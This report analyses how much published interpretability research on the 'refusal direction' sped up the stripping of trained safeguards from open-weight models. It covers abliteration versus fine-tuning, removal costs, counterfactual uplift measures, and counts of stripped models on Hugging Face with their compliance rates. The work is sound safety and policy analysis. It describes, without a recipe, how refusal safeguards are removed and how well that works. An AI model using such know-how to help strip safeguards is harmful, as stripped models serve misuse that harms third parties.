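# Measuring how much published interpretability research speeds up the removal of safeguards from open AI models

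## What open-model safeguards are and how they are removed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which are all language models. Their makers train the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, but other people have known how to remove this behavior since at least 2023. In 2024, interpretability researchers reported that refusal depends largely on one feature of a model's internal activity, and that erasing this feature disables refusal. Hobbyists turned the finding into a popular method for making models that do not refuse. Measuring how much difference publication made requires understanding what the safeguard is and why it can be removed.

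### Weights that nobody can take back

A language model is, in practice, a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text the model produces in response to the text it receives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, describes a scale of increasing access to models. A company can keep a model entirely to itself, let people use it through an app or a programming interface, or publish its weights. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", because most makers who publish weights keep back the training data and the training code.

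With a closed model, every request passes through the maker's computers, so the maker can monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, cut off a user, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the maker loses all of these powers over that copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that reached more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI had warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and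 that it could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

A maker can publish a corrected version of a model, but the old file still works. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights, points out that an update helps only where users choose to adopt it. Someone who wants a model that does not refuse has no reason to. Hosting sites can delete a file, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. The framework also notes that one modified copy can reach a large number of people. This matters for measurement because the number of people able to remove a model's safeguards may be tiny compared with the number who end up using a modified copy.

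Developers protect models in two ways. They can add separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, but these do little for a downloaded model because whoever runs it can switch them off. They can also train the model to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the weights, so the protection comes with the downloaded file. From here on, "safeguard" means this trained refusal.

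### How a model learns to refuse

Training has two main stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it, and acquires most of its knowledge. The resulting pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, but it has not been trained to hold a conversation or decline a request. It learns both in post-training. In the simplest version, developers show the model example requests with good answers and mix in some harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making these refusals about 5% of the examples is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

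Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, studied this stage under controlled conditions by training the same pretrained models in three ways. Pretrained Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 65.5% of one set of test prompts. Training on plain examples reduced this to 34.3%. Examples that also explained the reasoning behind each safety decision reduced it to 6.7%, and preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reduced it to 1.2%. However, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model refused rose from 6.0% before training to 59.6% with plain examples and 34.4% with preference training.

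The starting point of 65.5% is well short of 100%, and pretrained Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to only 33.3% of the same prompts. Pretrained models therefore don't comply with every request, and some of what looks like refusal is present before anyone trains for it. Most of the mechanism does seem to develop later, though. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed OLMo-3 through its training, using snapshots that its maker had published, and found only a weak precursor of refusal at the end of pretraining, when the model's representation of moral content was already almost fully formed.

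This order of events helps explain why refusal is so easy to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A model that declines to explain something usually still contains the explanation, so removing the refusal doesn't require teaching the model anything. Removing refusal does not, however, give a model knowledge that its maker kept out of the pretraining data, as OpenAI tried to do with hazardous biology in gpt-oss.

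### Three routes to a model that does not refuse

The easiest approach is to use a pretrained model as it is. Developers sometimes publish one alongside the chat version, and then users don't have to remove anything. A pretrained model is less convenient, though, because it continues text instead of answering questions. Users have to word their prompts to suit this, and the figures above suggest that the model still won't always comply.

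Fine-tuning, the older way of removing a chat model's safeguards, trains the model further on examples without refusals until its tendency to refuse fades. Several groups showed in 2023 that this works and only slightly reduces the model's general ability. It requires a training run and suitable examples, including answers to harmful requests. Qi and colleagues found in the same year that even innocent training data can weaken refusal, so a company adapting a model to its own business may damage the safeguard unintentionally. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defences can at most make the work burdensome.

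Abliteration is the hobbyists' name for the removal method that came out of the 2024 research. It edits the weights directly so that the internal signal behind refusal no longer appears. It requires no retraining or collection of harmful answers, which makes it simpler and cheaper than removing safeguards by fine-tuning. Both methods produce a stripped model, an ordinary file that anyone can copy and whose safeguards stay removed. A jailbreak prompt, by contrast, is a message worded to trick a model into complying. It leaves the weights unchanged and has to work afresh each time.

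### What "direction" means

While a language model processes a request, it keeps a list of numbers that later stages of the computation read and add to. In gpt-oss the list has 2,880 entries. If it had only two, each request would be a dot on a sheet of paper, and the dot's position would represent what the model has computed about the request so far.

In a two-dimensional sketch, the horizontal coordinate represents a request's topic, and the vertical coordinate represents whatever separates the requests the model refuses from those it answers. A harmless chemistry question might sit at (3, 1) and a harmful one at (3, 5). The refusal direction points straight up. Erasing it sets every vertical coordinate to zero, which moves both questions to (3, 0). They are still recognisably about chemistry, but the later stages of the model no longer receive the signal that triggers a refusal. Adding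 the direction can move the harmless question from (3, 1) to (3, 5), and the model then refuses it. A real model has thousands of dimensions, and the refusal direction can point at any angle through them. Erasing that one direction leaves the rest unchanged, which is why a model can lose its refusals and keep nearly everything else.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Before any modification, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and a separate program that classifies text as safe or unsafe confirmed that the models were producing harmful content and not just avoiding the usual phrases of apology. When the researchers added the direction while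 the models processed 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused a request for three health benefits of yoga with the explanation that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

The second result is less well known, but the argument depends on it. Erasing the direction stops the model from refusing, which suggests that refusal depends on that direction, but the same thing would happen if the erasure had simply damaged the model. Adding the direction back in makes the model refuse harmless requests, which is much harder to explain unless the direction carries the refusal signal.

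### An experiment about understanding

The work belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. The team had set out to find the "refusal circuit", the components inside a model that produce a refusal, according to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the forum post that announced the result in April 2024. They traced a rough outline of the circuit but learned little from it, so they moved to a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful request trigger the same internal feature. They predicted that erasing this feature would block refusal and injecting it would cause refusal. Neel Nanda, the project's main supervisor, later called the approach a "fallback idea".

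Removing refusal was therefore the experiment itself, because a claim about what causes refusal is hard to test without switching refusal off at some point. But the authors did more than the test required. They showed that the erasure could be written permanently into the weights, presented this as a new jailbreak method and compared it with existing ones. The forum post also included a working demonstration. They reasoned that publication added little risk because removal by fine-tuning was already well known. Even if the experiment was scientifically justified, it is open to question whether the permanent edit and the demonstration had to be published with it.

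### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues described their paper as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study, and said they did not know whether the direction represented refusal, since it might as easily have represented "harm" or "danger". Later work has confirmed that describing refusal with a single direction was a simplification.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) made the first major correction. It used a different search technique and found several directions that control refusal independently of one another. It also found cones of directions (fans of arrows, in the picture above), and any direction in a cone can control refusal. Other work that year, which *Minionese* (2026) summarises, distinguished a model's representation of harmfulness from its refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can still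 represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak makes it answer.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, also studied refusals for reasons other than safety. They assembled 11 sets of prompts, some harmful and others that were too incomplete to answer, asked for things the model cannot do, or treated it as though it had a body. Each set gave its own direction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, typical pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several came close to 0. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions mainly changed how the models refused, with one producing moral objections and another terse expressions of confusion. Erasing directions showed clearer differences between the kinds of refusal.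 When the safety direction was erased, safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible or humanising requests. All three models had between about 7 and 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds in much larger ones.

How completely a single direction controls refusal also varies between models. When Reblitz-Richardson erased one direction in three chat models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1. The edit was narrower than the original one, which may explain part of the Llama result. No single direction worked on gpt-oss-20b, where the best attempt that left the text coherent reversed 4% of refusals. However, in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) used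 a related intervention and obtained harmful responses to between 65% and 95% of requests across three models, including gpt-oss-20b. Both results can be correct because the interventions and tests differed, but they make it unwise to call any model immune after one failed attempt. These findings are also likely to change over time, since Nguyen and colleagues found that each of their three training methods left the refusal direction in a different place.

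These corrections matter less for measuring the effect of publication than they do for the science. Abliteration only needs the single-direction account to be close enough to true in the model being modified. But the Llama result shows that a model's label is poor evidence that its refusals are gone.

It is still unclear how much the 2024 paper contributed to the removal of safeguards. People had already made stripped models by fine-tuning, and pretrained versions of every model the paper studied were already public. After the paper, the number of stripped models grew into the thousands, many with "abliterated" in their names. Nanda has since written that he underestimated the demand, but also that jailbroken open models would have been available either way. Both statements can be true, but the first suggests the paper had a larger effect and the second a smaller one.

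## Defining the effect to be measured

The claim that the 2024 research sped up the removal of safeguards could mean that stripped models now appear sooner after a release, that they cost less to make, that more people can make them, or that more people use them and do harm with them. Any of these can change without the others. A new method can make removal far cheaper without making a stripped version of a popular model appear any sooner, and the number of stripped models can grow into the thousands while the amount of harm stays the same. Much of the disagreement about the paper comes from people talking about different quantities.

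### Observed minus counterfactual

For any quantity X, let X₁ be its value in the world as it is, where the researchers published in April 2024, and let X₀ be the value it would have had if they had not published then. X₀ is the counterfactual. The marginal uplift is the difference between the two:

ΔX = X₁ − X₀

| Quantity | What it measures | Marginal uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Release lag (L) | Days from the release of a source model (the model that someone later modifies) to its first working stripped version | ΔL = L₁ − L₀; negative means sooner |
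| Cost per removal (C) | Money, computing and skilled time needed to strip one model | ΔC = C₁ − C₀; negative means cheaper |
| People able (N) | People who could strip a given model with the skills and hardware they have | ΔN = N₁ − N₀ |
| Stripped models (M) | Distinct stripped models in circulation, made by any method | ΔM = M₁ − M₀ |
| Quality (Q) | The share of harmful test requests that a stripped model answers (its compliance rate), and how much of the source model's ability it keeps | ΔQ = Q₁ − Q₀, separately for each measure |
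| Users (U) | People who run a stripped model in a given period | ΔU = U₁ − U₀ |
| Harm (H) | Damage of a given kind, whatever tool people used to do it | ΔH = H₁ − H₀ |

Nobody can observe X₀. The value from before April 2024 is a poor substitute because hardware, fine-tuning software and the source models also changed after that date, so a before-and-after comparison would count the effects of all these changes as effects of the paper.

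The definitions of M and H are deliberately broad. Some people who abliterated a model would otherwise have fine-tuned one, so counting only abliterated models overstates ΔM. Similarly, a fraudster who uses a stripped model might have committed the same fraud with a pretrained one, in which case the fraud counts toward both H₁ and H₀.

Release lag depends on what counts as a "working" stripped version. Reblitz-Richardson's edited Llama-3.1 still refused 47.5% of harmful requests. An analyst who counts that model as working will find a shorter lag than one who requires, say, 90% compliance. Either threshold is defensible, but the analyst has to use the same one for L₁ and L₀.

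### A toy example

Suppose a company releases a chat model on day 0, and someone uploads an abliterated version on day 2. Without the 2024 research, the first version without safeguards would have been a fine-tuned one, finished on day 5. Then ΔL = 2 − 5 = −3, meaning access came three days sooner. ΔL is the same whether 10 or 1,000 copies follow, because it depends only on when the first one appears.

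The copies matter for other quantities. Suppose that after a year there are 1,000 distinct stripped versions, 950 of them abliterated and 50 fine-tuned, and that without the research hobbyists would have made 300 by fine-tuning. ΔM is then 1,000 − 300 = 700. Counting the abliterated versions would give 950 instead, and the effect on access would still be three days.

For users, suppose 40 new people a day start running a stripped version once one exists. By day 30 there are 28 × 40 = 1,120 users, against 25 × 40 = 1,000 in the counterfactual, so ΔU is 120. But if only 800 people ever want such a model, all of them have one by day 22 in the observed world and by day 25 in the counterfactual. ΔU is then zero by day 30, and a user count taken after a year would not show the three-day head start.

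Whether three days matter for harm depends on what people do with them. They could matter a lot to an attacker who wants help exploiting a software flaw that the vendor will fix on day 4, but they matter very little to someone who writes fraudulent emails all year round.

### What the researchers argued in 2024

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the forum post of 27 April 2024, has a short passage on whether it was right to publish a new way of jailbreaking a model's weights. The researchers pointed out that others had already shown how to undo safety training cheaply by fine-tuning on malicious examples, though the new method was simpler and cheaper still. They added that the makers of all the chat models in the study had also published the pretrained versions. They concluded that disclosing the method introduced no new risk.

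The claim about cost was sound. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* had described removing the safeguards from what was then Meta's largest open chat model with one graphics processor and less than $200. In the full paper, Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of their method at under $5 for a model of the same size. They also softened the conclusion, conceding that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for removal while maintaining that it does not substantially alter the risk of releasing open models.

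Both premises are about what was already possible. The price of fine-tuning is an estimate of C₀, and the public pretrained models are a substitute that was available with no lag. The conclusion is about H, so it follows only if cost and inconvenience were not stopping anyone who would go on to do harm.

Saving $195 per model probably makes little difference to a determined, funded group, but it may matter to hobbyists. Someone who wants to remove the safeguards from 50 models of that size would pay about $10,000 at the older price and $250 at the newer one, and would no longer need to collect training examples or manage 50 training runs. Many more people will spend $250 than $10,000 on a hobby like this. The same fall in cost can therefore have little effect on the most dangerous users and still multiply the number of models without safeguards.

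The premise about pretrained models is weaker, because a pretrained model is less useful than a chat model with its safeguards removed. Access to a pretrained model limits how much publication could have added for a patient and skilled user. That limit is weaker for everyone else, and it doesn't apply to chat models whose makers haven't released the pretrained version.

### Nanda's later view

Nanda returned to the question in a comment on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. He wrote it as a review of the post, and members of LessWrong, where it was posted, reassess posts at least a year old in an annual review. The review of 2024 posts opened on 1 December 2025 and its results came out on 7 February 2026, which dates the comment to that winter. By then Nanda could see what hobbyists had done with the method over nearly two years.

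He recalls reasoning in 2024 that anyone who cared enough about having a jailbroken model would fine-tune one, and that once one person had done so, others could use it. He now thinks he was wrong about demand. He guesses that the new method caught on because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning and because other people wrote good libraries and tutorials for it, which mattered most to hobbyists with little computing power. But he still believes that jailbroken open models "would have been available either way", and that the paper made no big difference to their availability. He suspects that its influence on other researchers outweighs all its effects on safeguards.

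Nanda's admission about demand concerns the number of stripped models, the number of people making them, and probably the number of users. "Available either way" is a loose statement about release lag, since it holds whether a stripped version would have appeared on day 5 or day 90. Nanda is claiming only that L₀ is finite, which leaves ΔL almost entirely open. Both of his statements can therefore be true, and a large ΔM is not evidence against the one about availability.

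*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the claim about availability. It reported that the safeguards of DeepSeek-R1 were easy to remove, as were those of the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then allowed customers to fine-tune. Customers of those three companies never receive the weights, so they can't edit a refusal direction out of them. The safeguards on those companies' models must have been removed by another method, which would have been available even without abliteration.

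The libraries and tutorials raise a problem of attribution. If they exist only because of the paper, their effects count as effects of publication, even though other people wrote them. If those people would otherwise have written equally good tools for fine-tuning, most of the effect on N would have happened anyway. Timing makes attribution harder. According to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), removal used to take time and deep expertise and became dramatically more accessible only "in recent months", about two years after the forum post. Publication in 2024 can have been at most one cause of the wider access in 2026, and an estimate of ΔN needs some account of the steps in between.

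### When one person is enough

Nanda argues that one willing person can supply everyone, because once someone has removed a model's safeguards and shared the file, nobody else has to repeat the work. If this holds everywhere, the cost of removal and the number of people able to do it hardly matter for access.

Suppose that n people are able to strip a particular model, and that each independently has a probability p of doing so and sharing the result. The probability that at least one of them does is

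P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a popular model with n = 1,000 and p = 1%, P is 99.996%. A stripped version is practically certain, so a method that lets ten times as many people make one can barely raise P. For an obscure model with n = 20 and the same p, P is only 18%, and a new method that raises n to 200 raises P to 87%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Publication increases access most for models that few people would otherwise have bothered to strip.

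The same goes for time. If willing people turn up at random, on average once a day, the expected wait for a stripped version is one day, and a tenfold increase in their number saves less than a day. If they turn up on average once every 200 days, the same increase saves 180 days. The average release lag across popular models could therefore barely change while the lag for obscure models fell by months. But obscure models also tend to have few users, so a large ΔL for them may come with a small ΔU.

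For very large models, the main obstacle is hardware. Few hobbyists own machines that can hold such a model, let alone train it further. Abliteration avoids the training run, so it should increase the number of people able to remove the safeguards, though they still need enough memory to load and edit the weights. One person may be enough to produce the modified file, but most people who would like to use it face a similar hardware barrier unless somebody makes a compressed copy.

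The argument fails completely for privately adapted models. If a company trains an open model further on its own documents and keeps the new weights private, outsiders can't remove that version's safeguards because they don't have the weights. A copy of the original model with its safeguards removed would lack what the company's training added. The same is true for a criminal group that has trained a model on its own material and finds that it still refuses some requests. Whoever holds the weights has to do the removal, so the cost and skill required matter directly to them. Private removals also leave no public trace, so a count of uploaded models misses this part of the effect.

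Even for popular models, one person is enough only if they share the result and it works. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and keeps the result private, or sells it to a few customers, hasn't supplied everyone. Someone must also be willing to do this for each new source model. Developers keep releasing models, so the supply depends on a number of people staying interested for years, which is easier when each removal takes little money and effort. The need for a willing person for every model is probably one reason the demand surprised Nanda.

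### The marginal-risk framework

Two months before the forum post, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) addressed a closely related question in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which these models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. They looked at seven kinds of misuse attributed to open models, including disinformation, cyberattacks, bioweapons and scams, and found that in most cases earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. They think the debate was so contentious partly because studies had examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

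*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step framework for assessing the risk that open models add. An analyst specifies the threat, works out the risk and the defences that would exist without open models, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty and assumptions.

Applying this to publication requires a different baseline. Kapoor and colleagues compare a world that has open models with one that doesn't. Here both worlds have open models, their pretrained versions, and the removal of safeguards by fine-tuning, but only one has the April 2024 research. The two comparisons can give very different answers. Someone might think that open models greatly increase the risk of some crime but that the paper added almost nothing to it, because fine-tuning had already made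 the safeguards ineffective. Kapoor and colleagues noted in February 2024 that users could fine-tune safeguards away, but also that a lack of expertise or computing power could still keep people from using open models. A method that requires less of either might lower those barriers.

Which row of the table matters depends on the threat. If the worry is a large number of unskilled people producing sexual images or harassment, the relevant quantities are N and U, and cheap tools could matter a great deal. A well-funded group seeking help with a weapon could have paid for fine-tuning, so the question is whether abliteration gave it a better model or gave it one sooner. Existing defences can keep ΔH small even when ΔU is large. For example, stolen passwords are less useful where accounts need a second proof of identity, and a recipe is less useful where suppliers check who buys the ingredients.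 But defences that depend on attackers being few may fail as ΔU grows.

The forum post's argument leaves out some of these steps. The researchers describe the existing risk and infer that nothing was added, but they don't specify a threat, consider defences or say how confident they are. Covering all three may be a lot to expect of one passage in a preview of a paper. Nanda is more candid about uncertainty in the comment but doesn't specify a threat either, so neither text supports an estimate of ΔH.

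The framework has its own weakness when applied to publication. Because it compares each new step with whatever came before, a long series of small steps can pass the test one at a time. Suppose ten papers each cut the cost of removal by 20%. Each cut could truthfully be called marginal, since the previous paper had already made removal almost as cheap, but together they would lower the cost by 89%, from $200 to about $21. An estimate for the 2024 paper alone therefore can't show how much a policy of always publishing such work would add, and a disclosure rule has to address that policy.

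## Counting stripped models and their downloads

The number of distinct stripped models, M, has the clearest public record of the quantities defined above. Most stripped models are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish model files, and three studies have counted them there. Their totals range from 8,608 to 12,182. The totals are roughly similar mostly by coincidence, because the studies cover different periods and count different things.

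*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) investigates which models cybercriminals build on. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) surveys how people alter and redistribute open models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) distinguishes between people who strip safeguards from models and people who copy the stripped models.

| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
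|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to 1 July 2025 | Up to 9 September 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| What counts | Any language model without safeguards, including those that never had any | Any language model that matches one of 18 keywords | A model whose trained refusals somebody intentionally removed, and copies of it |
| Candidates | 17,104, mostly from keyword search | Keyword search only | 17,727, from keyword search and 15 prolific accounts |
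| Sorting | A graph of which models people made from which | Rules that exclude other kinds of model | Classification by GPT-5 |
| Result | 11,598 | 8,608 | 3,471 originals, 8,164 repackaged copies and 547 merges |

A repackaged copy is a compressed or converted upload of a model that somebody else has stripped, and a merge blends the weights of several models. All three studies count repositories, the pages where people upload models, so two uploads of the same weights count twice.

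*Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on the platform on 28 February 2026, days before 10a Labs stopped collecting data. The 12,182 stripped models, counting originals, copies and merges, come to less than 0.5% of that total, although the total also includes image, speech and other models.

### How each study recognizes a stripped model

Running every model to see whether it refuses would show which ones have been stripped, but it isn't practical. Lin and colleagues estimated that installing each of the 700,000 language models on the platform in June 2024 would take at least ten minutes, or more than 13 years in total on one machine. All three studies therefore rely mainly on information from uploaders.

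Sokhansanj's method is the simplest. A program searched names, tags and descriptions for words and word stems such as "uncensored", "abliterat", "unsafe", "unlock" and "roleplay", then discarded anything that was clearly not a language model and kept ambiguous cases. The resulting 8,608 repositories probably include some ordinary models, because a model for fantasy role-play may never have had its refusals removed and "unlock" could describe many other things. The search also misses stripped models whose makers used other words.

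Lin and colleagues also tried to find stripped models whose descriptions don't say that they are stripped. In their graph, every model and training dataset is a point, and arrows run from each one to whatever people made from it. One model's description, for example, doesn't mention refusals, but it lists a training dataset known to contain harmful material, and the model was made from another that had no safeguards. Using a principle the researchers call "guilt by association", a neural network learned from labelled examples how to combine such clues and then labelled the rest.

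Their definition covers models that lack safeguards for any reason, including pretrained models that nobody has altered. That makes sense in a study of what criminals can use, but it is too broad for ΔM, because research on removing refusals can't have produced a model that never had any.

10a Labs' definition is the closest to this report's use of "stripped". Its researchers searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and added everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. They then used GPT-5 to sort each candidate into one of five groups: originals, repackaged copies, merges, datasets and false hits.

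### How accurate the sorting is

Only Lin and colleagues compared ways of sorting models. They tested them on 2,436 models with known labels, half with safeguards and half without. The graph method labelled 98.85% correctly, compared with 85.43% for a language model that read the descriptions and 74.18% for keyword matching.

The "known" labels also came from descriptions, however. The models without safeguards either had an "uncensored" tag or appeared in an online directory of such models. The others came from companies and non-profit organizations that described their safety training. The test therefore measures how well each method's results match what makers say about their models. The cases were also fairly clear, so 98% would be harder to reach on a random selection of role-play models.

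The graph did not find 98% of all the stripped models on the platform, because it could sort only the candidates it was given. Keyword search had supplied 15,732 of the 17,104 candidates, so a stripped model with an unusual name and an empty description probably never entered the graph.

The 74% figure for keywords is a reason to doubt Sokhansanj's total, but it can't be used to correct it. The two keyword lists differ, and it is unclear from the published averages whether keywords mostly missed models without safeguards, which would make a count too low, or mostly caught ordinary models, which would make it too high. In 10a Labs' search, GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of the candidates as false hits. If the same share of Sokhansanj's repositories were false hits, about 6,000 would remain.

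The 30.3% is the share of candidates that GPT-5 rejected, not an error rate, and nobody checked whether those rejections were correct. 10a Labs did not measure precision (the share of the models it counted that really are stripped) or recall (the share of stripped models that it found). The nearest available check is the 85.43% in Lin's test, which used Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model than GPT-5, for a similar task. People could fill the gap with fairly little work by labelling a few hundred random candidates by hand, including some that GPT-5 rejected.

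Comparing two lists can also help estimate how many models both searches missed. If one list has *a* models, the other has *b*, and *m* appear on both, a standard estimate of the true total is *ab*/*m*. Lists of 8,000 and 10,000 models with 5,000 in common would suggest a total of 16,000. The formula assumes that the searches were independent, but all three searches began with similar words and would tend to miss the same models, so the estimate would probably be too low.

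### Whether the models comply

A model's label doesn't prove that its safeguards are gone, so two of the studies tested small samples of models. Sokhansanj gave 50 harmful requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting partial help as compliance and nonsense as non-compliance. Sokhansanj also judged 300 of the answers and agreed with GPT-5 on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of them.

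Lin and colleagues tested 84 models labelled in their graph as lacking safeguards and 22 labelled as having them, using 55 requests, five in each of 11 categories of harm. On average, the first group complied with 69.29% of requests and the second with 23.12%. The first group's compliance varied widely by category. It answered 89% of the requests about malware but only 40% of those for adult content.

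The two results are less comparable than they look because the studies scored answers differently. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of 227 stock phrases of refusal. Harmless rambling would therefore count as compliance, whereas Sokhansanj would have counted nonsense as a failure. Lin's method would also miss answers that apologize and then give the full instructions. *Guardrails Under Test*, an account of a 2026 pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, reports this pattern in 15% of answers from 27 models, most of which still had their safeguards.

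Figures also change between versions of the same paper. The September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gave compliance rates of 18.8% and 74.1%. The published version, a month later, revised them to 19.2% and 80.0%, but 10a Labs still quoted the older 74.1% figure in 2026.

Some stripped models have compliance rates well above either average. The two in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests. In *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, Orr (2026) reports that six models stripped by his company, Alice, complied with 96% to 100% of 110 requests. Part of the gap may come from different questions and scoring. But the models that hobbyists have uploaded over several years will also include early attempts and failures, which testers can avoid by using a recent tool on models they choose. The averages of 69% and 80% are therefore better evidence of what was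 on the platform in 2025, and Orr's figures of what somebody could make in 2026.

Multiplying a census total by the average compliance rate doesn't give the number of working models. An average of 80% could come from 80 models that always comply and 20 that never do, or from 100 that each comply four times in five. Sokhansanj's results for 20 modified models are nearer to the second case, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. If "working" means at least 90% compliance, probably only a handful of Sokhansanj's 20 models would qualify, while at 50% nearly all of them would. Because the selection favored large and recent models from different families, even a precise count among those 20 wouldn't give the share of working models among all 8,608.

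### Which method produced them

Lin and colleagues also had two people read the models' descriptions and files to find out how their makers had produced them. The two readers could tell for 11,368 of the 11,598 models.

| Method | Models | Share of all 11,598 | Compliance of 12 sampled models | Compliance of the models they came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression of an existing model | 8,647 | 75% | 68.1% | 71.9% |
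| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 14% | 77.6% | 20.6% |
| Merging | 744 | 6% | 65.8% | 62.5% |
| Abliteration | 548 | 5% | 68.0% | 12.5% |

The four counts add up to 11,559, so about 190 models must appear in more than one row.

Fine-tuning and abliteration each raised compliance by about 56 percentage points, turning models that mostly refused into models that mostly complied. Abliteration therefore doesn't seem to have produced more compliant models than fine-tuning, the older method. The fine-tuned models ended up almost ten points more compliant, but with 12 models for each method, that difference could be chance. Merging and compression hardly changed compliance, since most of their starting models already lacked safeguards.

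The 5% for abliteration is a poor measure of its importance, because compressed copies of abliterated models are counted in the first row. Excluding that row leaves 2,912 models, of which 19% came from abliteration, 26% from merging and 56% from training or fine-tuning. More than a year after the forum post, fine-tuning, the older method, still accounted for about three times as many originals as abliteration. The comparison somewhat favors fine-tuning, because it had a head start of at least a year and its row includes models that learned from uncensored data and never had refusals to remove.

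NPR reported in May 2026, in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, that abliterated models now outnumbered those stripped by other methods on Hugging Face, reversing the earlier order. The finding came from NCITE, a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. The change followed a surge in production that began in November 2025. The exact shares for this later period are unknown because 21% of the originals in 10a Labs' data show no sign of which technique their makers used.

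### The trouble with searching for a name

NPR also reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. This tenfold rise is not a direct measure of the research's effect, because some of it was inevitable once the name was new. The word "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", came only after the 2024 research. *What does abliteration actually cost* recounts how a hobbyist then packaged the finding as a software library. Models stripped in 2023 could not have had the word in their names, so any count of the name has to start from zero in 2024, even if the total number of stripped models was growing no faster than before.

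In Lin's monthly figures, which don't depend on the word, new models without safeguards rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, so the growth began a year before the forum post. The correction is to count models stripped by every method, date each by its upload, and look for a change in the total.

The name also doesn't distinguish originals from copies. Lin and colleagues found 548 abliterated models in July 2025, fewer than NPR reported for the year before. Both figures can be right if NPR's includes repackaged copies, which Lin and colleagues counted separately under compression. The 6,000 probably include copies too, since 10a Labs had found 3,471 originals by all methods three months earlier.

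### Copies and vanished accounts

10a Labs counts 8,164 copies of 3,471 originals and calculates an average of 2.4 copies per original. Counting every repository as a separate stripped model would therefore overstate M by a factor of about three. Lin's data have the same problem, with a higher ratio of roughly 2.9 compressed models for each uncompressed one. Lin's ratio treats merges as originals, and treating 10a Labs' merges the same way lowers its ratio to 2.0.

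The average of 2.4 copies per original combines very unequal cases. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the remaining originals had about 1.9 each. The study also covers only uploads from January 2024 onward, so it would count a 2024 copy of a 2023 model but not the original. Multiplying another count of originals by 2.4 is therefore unlikely to give the right number of copies.

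The simplest way to correct the estimate of M is to leave out the copies. 10a Labs' data then give 3,471 to 4,018 models for the 26 months, depending on whether merges count. Copies still matter for U, the number of users, because a compressed version may be the only one that fits on an ordinary computer.

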